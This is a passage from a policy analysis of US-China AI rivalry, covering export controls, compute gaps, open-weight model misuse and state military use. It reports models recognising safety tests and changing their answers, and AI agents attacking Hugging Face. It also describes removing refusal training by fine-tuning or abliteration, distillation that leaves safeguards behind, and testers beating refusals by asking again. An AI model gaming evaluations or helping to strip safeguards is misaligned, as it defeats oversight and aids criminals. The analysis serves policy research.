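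Changes in the American lead over China offer another way to test whether American companies hurry because of China or because of each other. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese models fell further behind while the leading American companies stayed close to one another. The companies should then have eased off only if China was the reason for their hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back that autumn, which fits the China explanation. But the hacking incidents came at about the same time and could explain it equally well. A period in which the lead changed without any major incident would be a better test.

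A common speed limit would also help to distinguish companies' motives for rushing. Suppose every American developer had to wait 60 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. No company would lose ground to an American rival. Companies that had hurried only because of each other should accept the rule, while those worried about China should ask for an exemption whenever a Chinese model came close to matching theirs. A company that objected even when China was far behind would probably be more concerned about lost revenue than about China, or doubt that the wait made anyone safer.

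The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could collect some of this evidence. If they had access to the discussions before a launch, they could record which competitors people mentioned, which tests were dropped or added, and whether the decision changed as a result. They could publish totals across several companies without revealing any company's plans.

Researchers could also repeat the race experiment with more groups. One would have no rival, another would face a company from the same country, and a third would face a company from a hostile country, all with the same payoffs for each move. Comparing the first two groups would show whether competition makes people less careful, and comparing the last two would show whether a rival from a hostile country makes them even less careful. Officials and AI executives would be better participants than online volunteers,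 although they would cost more to recruit.

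## Whether export controls buy time for safety

Amodei's plan for slowing down relies on chip controls to give the United States a long enough lead. It works only if the controls keep China behind and American companies or their government use the extra time to make AI safer. There is far more evidence about the controls' effect on China than about how Americans use the time.

### How the controls work

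Chips are easier to control than most other inputs to AI because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, while ideas spread through papers and staff. A company that wants to sell a listed chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. Similar controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to replace the missing chips with its own.

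The rules have changed often since October 2022. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes expansions in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and some models' weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it loosened the controls on sales to China, and in November it tightened them on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

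The controls matter because China's own chips are worse and scarcer. Chhabra's *Statement for the Record* (Anthropic, December 2025) estimates that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably have about a hundred times as many made. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's per-chip advantage over Huawei is five to eight times and could reach 17 times by 2027. According to a forecast in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, China will not match Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, until the end of 2027, when Nvidia's newest chip would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. The two forecasts differ on the size of the gap in 2027, but both show it growing.

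### How Chinese companies get American chips

Smugglers buy chips in a country where the sale is legal and send them on to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These amounts are tiny, but C4ADS counted only chips named in the records. US prosecutors have charged 17 people with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars.

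A Chinese company can also rent American chips in a data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia. No chip enters China, so for years the controls did not clearly apply. Asia Times describes a newspaper investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Washington blacklisted Inspur in 2023 but not Aivres, and ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using servers that Aivres supplied.

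Some Chinese companies may have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Such sales had required a licence since 2023, but Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had been getting Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS stated in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States.

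The last route is legal export under licence. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some of these chips, including the H200. The text in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount the seller ships to customers in the United States. An outside laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

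Even a sale that follows these rules may leave the United States with less compute. CNAS (2026) reports that the main limit on building more data centres is the capacity of the factories that make AI chips. While that lasts, a chip made for China takes up factory time that could have gone to an American order.

### The November 2026 rule

A new Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. Because the licence requirement applies to the chip itself, the rule avoids the question of whether renting out a chip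 counts as an export.

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that compute becomes significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, while frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of chips. An operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's compute across several linked data centres.

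The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips will need a licence, and one that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Inspectors may struggle to police this exemption, since the same chips can train a language model.

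The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to use these countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sellers report the shipments. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten export controls on those countries.

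This licensing system does not ban Chinese companies from renting data-centre capacity. BIS will review applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so the administration could approve many of them as part of a trade deal.

### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how long enforcement can take. According to C4ADS, it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, about 300 times the value of the smuggled chips that C4ADS could trace. Senator Cotton's office (2025) called it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and American officials also suspected it of sending chips to China. Before November, sending the chips would have been illegal, but renting out the computing power was not clearly so.

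A joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection.

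Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that Commerce delayed the blacklisting for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it. President Trump suggested another motive, saying the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the November rule, rather than the office that normally writes export controls.

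Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. The company denies wrongdoing, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Nvidia's own checks had found no sign of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing, which also covers six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, refers to a "significant risk" of diversion and does not say that any took place. The listing makes it very hard for these companies to buy more chips, but the ones they already have will keep working.

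### How large the compute gap could become

Most estimates put American compute at five to ten times China's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of world compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven.

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how US policy could change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, it stops the renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how many chips China makes itself.

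| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output is low | Gap in 2030 if it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects enforcement to double the compute gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the output of Chinese factories matters about as much as American policy. If that output is low, enforcing the controls leaves China with less than a third of the relative compute it would get from a bargain, but the gain from enforcement is much smaller if output is high.

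Rhodium thinks Washington will probably do something in between, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree with each other. The United States would then suffer some of the harms of confrontation without getting the 12-fold gap.

### From compute to faster research

More compute does not speed up research in proportion. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and the extra ones are usually less promising.

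*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has 9 times as much compute as China. The United States divides its compute among more developers, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI.

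That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. In general, if the compute ratio is C, the ratio of research speeds is C^p, and the square root corresponds to p = 0.5. If research parallelises perfectly, p is 1, and the worse it parallelises, the closer p is to 0. Nobody knows the true value of p, so we should check how much depends on it.

| p | Speed of the US laboratory relative to its rival | Speed if it moves half its compute to safety |
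|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.32 |
| 0.7 | 2.40 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.75 |

At p = 0.5, the American laboratory does in a year what would take its rival more than 22 months. At p = 0.3, the same work would take the rival about 17 and a half months. If research parallelises badly, then, chip controls widen the lead less, but moving compute to safety also slows research less. At p = 0.3, a laboratory that gives up half its research compute loses 19% of its speed, compared with 50% at p = 1.

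By the same arithmetic, a steady, slower pace leaves the American laboratory more compute for safety than going at full speed and then stopping. The laboratory needs only 29% of its compute (1 divided by 3.5) to match its rival's speed, whatever p is, and could spend the other 71% on safety all year. If it instead ran at full speed until it had done a year of its rival's work, it would have only 47% of the year left for safety at p = 0.5.

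Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States did not. If the largest American developer had a fifth of American compute, it would have only 1.8 times as much as China's pooled total, and its research would be about 1.34 times as fast. The case for pacing is much weaker with that margin, particularly if the Chinese project also copied American work.

Some of the advantage would remain even if research speeds were equal, because the United States could run more AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, Parrack calculates that the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. This assumes a single American research effort. If three American laboratories each matched China's research compute, the United States would have 15 times as much left.

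### Whether a compute lead becomes a lead in AI

Chinese models are much less far behind than they would be if compute decided everything. Wang estimates a seven-fold advantage in compute but a lead of only six to nine months in models. In August 2026, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues) judged the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. The best Chinese models had fallen further behind by December, but that change is very recent.

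RAND argued in 2025 that a Chinese company with far less compute than its American competitors could still train a good model, because American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train their best ones. The shortage still hurts the Chinese company, which can try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. This also suggests that compute could matter more from now on, because automated researchers need chips to run on.

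*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the growth of AI time horizons to the growth of compute. If that link holds, a country whose compute grows more slowly will also see its AI improve more slowly. But the model assumes that compute, not labour, limits new methods, and its results would not hold if AI could improve itself through better software alone.

Distillation can shrink the lead that export controls create. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. MiniMax still had the highest-ranked Chinese model this December. It may have partly made up for having fewer chips through talent and what it could learn from other companies' models.

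Theft could wipe out the lead, because chip controls don't stop a spy from copying a model's weights. Parrack thinks American laboratories are not on course to withstand a state's hackers. The blogger Harjas notes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026) that a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. China would still need chips to run a stolen model that does AI research, so controls would limit how many copies it could use, but they would not restore the lead gained in the months spent building the model.

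Export controls probably preserve some of the American lead over China, and more of it if AI takes over research. The compute ratio alone doesn't imply a lead of several years, because China can copy much of the work.

### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

The November rule does not require American developers to be more careful. BIS justifies it by citing the danger that China could use advanced AI for weapons, espionage and disinformation. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy for the United States to reach AGI first. The other half is to build up American compute as fast as possible. A government following that strategy would treat a longer lead as a success and keep going, which is roughly what Trump said in September he would do.

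Little evidence since 2022 suggests that export controls make developers slow down. When OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back this autumn, neither gave the lead over China as a reason. Perhaps developers had less reason to slow down in 2023 because their models were weaker. That would excuse them, but supporters of the argument that controls buy time for safety would still have no example to cite.

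In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a detailed proposal for using a lead. They want AI companies to publish how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from making models more capable. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for this work and 4% for other research, including safety. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They don't think a year is likely to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

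Combining their figures with Parrack's gives a rough estimate of how much chip controls could help. Suppose an American laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute cut the share it used for capabilities research from 64% to 15%, while the rival stayed at 64%. The American laboratory would then have 0.82 times as much compute for capabilities research as its rival, and its research would be about 9% slower at p = 0.5. If enforcement doubled the laboratory's advantage to 7 times, as Rhodium expects it to double the national gap, the laboratory would be about 28% faster even with the 15% cap. The inputs are guesses and illustrations, but in this case controls would determine whether the laboratory fell behind or stayed ahead during a slowdown.

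*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the American laboratory might not fall behind even without tighter controls, because its slowdown would leave Chinese developers less to copy. Most safety rules are also far milder than a 15% cap, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their burden is small compared with a ten-fold advantage in compute. If so, the United States can already take ordinary precautions, and wanting a longer lead is no reason to delay them.

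### Self-reliance and hostility

Huang objects that controls push China into making its own chips. If China would produce few chips under a bargain but many under enforcement, Rhodium's figures put the gap in 2030 at 5 times either way. The controls would then have provided a larger advantage for only a few years.

Some evidence supports the objection. The Cipher Brief cites DeepSeek's R1, built without the newest chips, as a sign that efficient methods can offset scarcity. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* predicts that China will be self-reliant in memory chips by 2027 or 2028, though this is one consultancy's forecast and memory is only part of an AI system. The American Action Forum adds that controls cost American companies sales, which competitors in countries with looser rules can pick up.

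Beijing's chipmaking programmes predate the export controls and have not made China independent of foreign chips. Chhabra notes that in 2024 the country still imported over $400 billion of semiconductors, more than it spent on any other import. The controls may still have made these programmes more urgent by sending customers to Huawei, as Huang argues.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well Chinese chip factories are doing. ChinaTalk's assessment raises the possibility that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more of Huawei's chips than people think, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fewer. That would mean the controls had leaked badly but also that China was further from replacing foreign factories, so the same number of Huawei chips can support opposite conclusions about policy.

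It is harder to say whether controls make China more hostile. Beijing condemns them, and Trump evidently worried about its reaction to a blacklisting. But the November rule came out on the day he left for Asia to see Xi Jinping, and the two still met. Anthropic goes further, claiming that China is most likely to cooperate on safety if the United States defends its advantage in compute, but one meeting is weak support for that. If controls do make China more hostile, under Armstrong's model the added hostility could cancel out the benefit of a longer lead.

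The rule may also reduce goodwill toward the United States in other countries. Companies from Malaysia and Brazil, which are not US adversaries, now need an American licence to buy chips that a company from California can buy without one. This gives governments already worried about dependence another reason to consider Huawei.

### What 2027 could reveal

The February deadline will be an unusually good test of the controls because some Chinese developers rent a lot of compute abroad while others rely mostly on chips at home. If BIS refuses most licences and the heavy renters then release weaker models than the others, or release them later, the controls are working. If both groups keep the same distance from American models, then either rented compute mattered less than distillation and talent, or the companies have found another way to get compute. Licence decisions would have to be public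 for anyone to make this comparison properly.

Researchers could test whether controls drive self-reliance by checking whether Chinese companies' orders for Huawei's chips fall in the months after H200 deliveries and rise after refusals. That pattern would support Huang's argument. Steady orders would suggest that Beijing's own policy was driving demand for Huawei's chips.

Audited figures on how companies use their compute, of the kind Larsen and Dean propose, would show whether companies are using the US lead to work on safety. If the share of compute going to safety research rose as the gap with China widened, that would be the first real evidence that export controls buy time for safety. If the gap grew from 6 times to 12 times and the share stayed at a few percent, the controls would have lengthened the US lead without making US AI any safer.

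## Whether national AI programmes spread the means of misuse

Criminals and terrorists need only a model good enough for their purpose and a way to use it without the developer stopping them. Open-weight models make this possible, because anyone can run one on a private computer. The national programmes most likely to help criminals are therefore those that publish strong models, and so far these are mostly Chinese.

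### Why followers publish their models

A company that trails the leaders has trouble selling access to its model, because customers who pay for a hosted service usually want the best one. It can still attract customers by giving the model away, which lets them adapt it and keep their data on their own servers. This matters to foreign companies that would never send their documents to a server in China. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the leading models.

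Publishing a model also saves its developer compute. A company that hosts a model needs chips to serve every user, but people who download it run it on their own. This suits Chinese developers, who have been short of chips since the American export controls of October 2022. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes those controls and OpenAI's breakthrough a month later as two shocks that hit China's developers together. If the shortage pushed them towards open release, the controls encouraged the kind of release that is hardest to police.

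A popular model can also become a standard that is hard to leave, as Nvidia's software has, and the developer can charge for it later. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

### What happens to the safeguards

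A developer that hosts its own model can back up its refusal training with filters and account checks. If someone gets past these safeguards, the developer can fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Refusal training is the only safeguard contained in a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can undo it by training the model a little more on examples in which it answers harmful requests. Another method, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the internal activity that accompanies a refusal.

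*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task. The testers got past these refusals without the methods above, by asking a few more times.

### How distillation leaves safeguards behind

Distillation can separate ability from safeguards before anyone tampers with a model:

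1. The follower sends a leading model many thousands of questions, such as programming problems.
2. It keeps the good answers and discards the mistakes and refusals.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

When a company trains a student model on answers from a leading developer's model, the student can learn to program from the code in those answers. It does not acquire the developer's filters and account checks, because they are not part of the answers. It learns to refuse requests only if the company leaves refusals in the training data or adds its own, and a company that wants a model that programs better may do neither. The student may also learn to attack software even if its training data contains no attacks, because finding a bug to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

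Kimi K3 may be an example. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. Moonshot would have had to work fast, because Fable was on public sale for only about 18 days before K3 came out on 16 July 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, but UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or attack networks.

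K3 did not match the best models, though. On 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

### Tests of American, Chinese and Indian models

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, has published the best-known comparisons. DeepSeek did far worse than its American rivals in CAISI's September 2025 jailbreak test. Those rivals included OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Anyone can download gpt-oss too, so open release alone probably does not explain the difference.

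China does better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated bad intention, so a criminal who didn't reveal their purpose would get help.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

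The setup favoured the American models. CAISI accessed them through cloud services with their developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use for its customers. This is the right comparison for assessing the risk from criminals who download models, but a poorer guide to how careful Z.ai is with its own service.

CAISI also has a national interest in the result. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and has put Z.ai on its trade blacklist, and its duties include protecting American technology from foreign regulation. The Just Security article proposes using such tests as evidence for restricting Chinese models. But CAISI has published results favourable to a Chinese competitor, including that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2. Britain's institute also endorsed the finding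 about K3, although Britain is not neutral between the US and China.

Other researchers have found Chinese models more cautious in some ways. *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for use in education, reported in August that Chinese models scored 94.7% to 99.7% on refusing requests they should refuse, while American models scored 39.5% to 50.4%. Some of these requests were about topics sensitive only in a particular region. But when the testers tried to trick the models, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

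A model that refuses often is not necessarily safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Much less testing has been published on other middle powers' models than on Chinese ones.

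Nationality explains only part of the variation in model safety. *Who Judges the Judges?* (September 2026), a study of four Chinese models, found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Chinese and American models may also behave better in tests than in use. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores for recognising a test and adjusting answers of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

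### What the best models can do to a network

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest hacking test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

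GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which many criminals could afford.

A real attack would be harder, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model after removing its safeguards, not what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do.

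Criminals are already using weaker models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the attacks had become cheap largely because hackers combine ready-made attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so some criminals can still use a model whose weights are secret.

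So far AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC says the attackers are exploiting only known kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

### How long defenders have

Defenders can prepare for a new ability in the time between a closed model gaining it and an open-weight model catching up. In the summer of 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

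An earlier case tests this method. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Adding four to seven months gives a date between August and November, but Kimi K3 completed the attack in July, after about three months. However, it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven.

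A success rate of one in ten may be enough for a criminal. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88% in 20. AISI put the cost of a long run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so a gang could easily pay for 20. However, ten tests are too few to establish K3's true success rate, and failed attempts on a real network may set off alarms.

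OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model known to have solved Zero Energy, in early September 2026. Different lags give these dates for an open-weight model of equal ability:

| Lag | Open-weight model catches up | Time left from 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Early December 2026 | Almost none |
| 4 months | Early January 2027 | About 1 month |
| 7 months | Early April 2027 | About 4 months |
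| 10 months | Early July 2027 | About 7 months |

AISI's latest range therefore leaves defenders one to four months. Nearly three months had passed when AISI announced the result, so earlier publication would have helped defenders a good deal.

The true lag could be longer. AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April, and Chinese models fell further behind in general ability in the autumn. But a longer lag would only delay the problem. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as how far behind they are. K3 can already attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in, and it will still be able to do so when the best closed models are years ahead.

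Defenders are using the time to fix weaknesses. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed over a thousand in one month. A fix protects only the people who install it, and a small hospital may well take longer than four months to install it.

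Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders also cannot use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a hospital can't risk one accidentally shutting down its systems.

### Why biology is different

A model can carry out a whole hacking attack itself, but someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

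This is much better evidence than a test in which a model answers questions, and a reason not to treat GLM-5.2's willingness to discuss biology as proof that it could help someone make a weapon. But a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and AI has improved a great deal since. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so people can already download a model that is probably better than the ones in the trial. The trial cannot show whether it would help them.

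### The case for open models

Open models help defenders too. A bank can run one on its own computers without showing an outside company its security weaknesses, and no supplier can alter or withdraw it. AISI lists both advantages and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights.

A filter that blocks attackers can also hinder defenders, because both need to examine malicious code. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) credits a Chinese model with helping to stop the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Wei was arguing for more open AI governance, and one incident does not show whether attackers or defenders benefit more on balance.

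Keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety, since OpenAI's own systems carried out the attack. If a few American companies held all the strongest models, everyone else would depend on those companies' competence and the US government's goodwill, as the Korean members of Project Glasswing did in June.

National developers are also subject to national law. Webster notes that China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Since 2024 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has run a regular safety benchmark, which ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* praises for its frequent updates. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that, as GLM-5.2 neared the frontier in July, policy analysts thought Beijing might soon tighten its rules.

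Chinese law can require a developer to test its model or keep the weights private, but it can do little about a gang in Brazil that has already downloaded them. The Chinese government also has less reason to care about that gang's victims than about its own citizens.

### Sovereignty without open release

A country can build and control its own AI model without letting everyone download it. South Korea, for example, could keep the weights of a national model on servers in Seoul and use the model to run its ministries. It would be as safe from a foreign cut-off as if it had published the weights, though it would still have to guard them against theft.

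The number of national programmes matters less for misuse than the quality of the best open model. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in June, and K3 overtook it at hacking in July. A weaker Indian model that summer would have helped criminals only if it had been better at a particular task or in a language that fraudsters needed.

More national programmes would matter for misuse if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models. Criminals would then have to use old Chinese models or the best new ones from elsewhere. If five other countries were publishing models nearly as good as China's, the ban would hardly slow criminals down. Having several suppliers protects a small state from losing access to AI, but it also makes it harder for any government to cut off access to a dangerous ability.

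Delaying the release of weights could reconcile some of these aims. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model. If it had offered K3 only as a hosted service for the first six months, it could have watched for abuse while defenders studied what the model could do. States that rely on open models would still have got the weights, but later. But a competitor might publish first and win the users, and this same pressure discourages other precautions.

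### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from investigations of real attacks. If the NCSC and the FBI recorded which model each attacker used and how the attacker got it, they could tell whether open weights matter more than stolen accounts and illegal resellers. If most attackers used hosted models through resellers, restricting open release would do less good than checking customers more carefully.

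Researchers could measure how much a national programme adds to the means of misuse by testing each new open model, with its refusals removed, against the best open model already available. The programme adds to those means if its model can do something harmful that the earlier one could not, or can do it much more cheaply. To test the effect of distillation, researchers could train two copies of a small model on a leading model's answers, removing the refusals from one copy's training data, and compare how well each copy hacks and how often it refuses.

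Researchers need to repeat the novice biology trial with a current open-weight model whose safeguards have been removed. If novices again did no better with the model than without it, fear of biological weapons would be a weak reason to restrict today's open models. If they did clearly better, that would be a strong reason to delay the next ones, since nobody could take back the weights already published.

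## Misuse by states themselves

A government can get round the safeguards that hinder criminals by removing them from a model it owns or pressing its supplier to remove them.

### How rivalry creates demand

A government that fears a rival's weapons often wants similar ones. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other machines within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. An opponent that can jam radio signals also pushes an army towards weapons that choose their own targets, because a drone that loses contact with its operator must either pick a target itself or fail.

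An outside supplier can sometimes refuse to help a state misuse technology. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could not have done this if Israel had kept the recordings in its own data centre. Technological independence therefore protects both a country's hospitals and its intelligence agencies from being cut off by foreign suppliers.

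Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to gather intelligence. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company could not enforce the ban on downloaded copies.

Domestic companies can refuse as well, though a government can often find another supplier. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Palantir now supplies Maven's main software.

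### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for military customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But the company still banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

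That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

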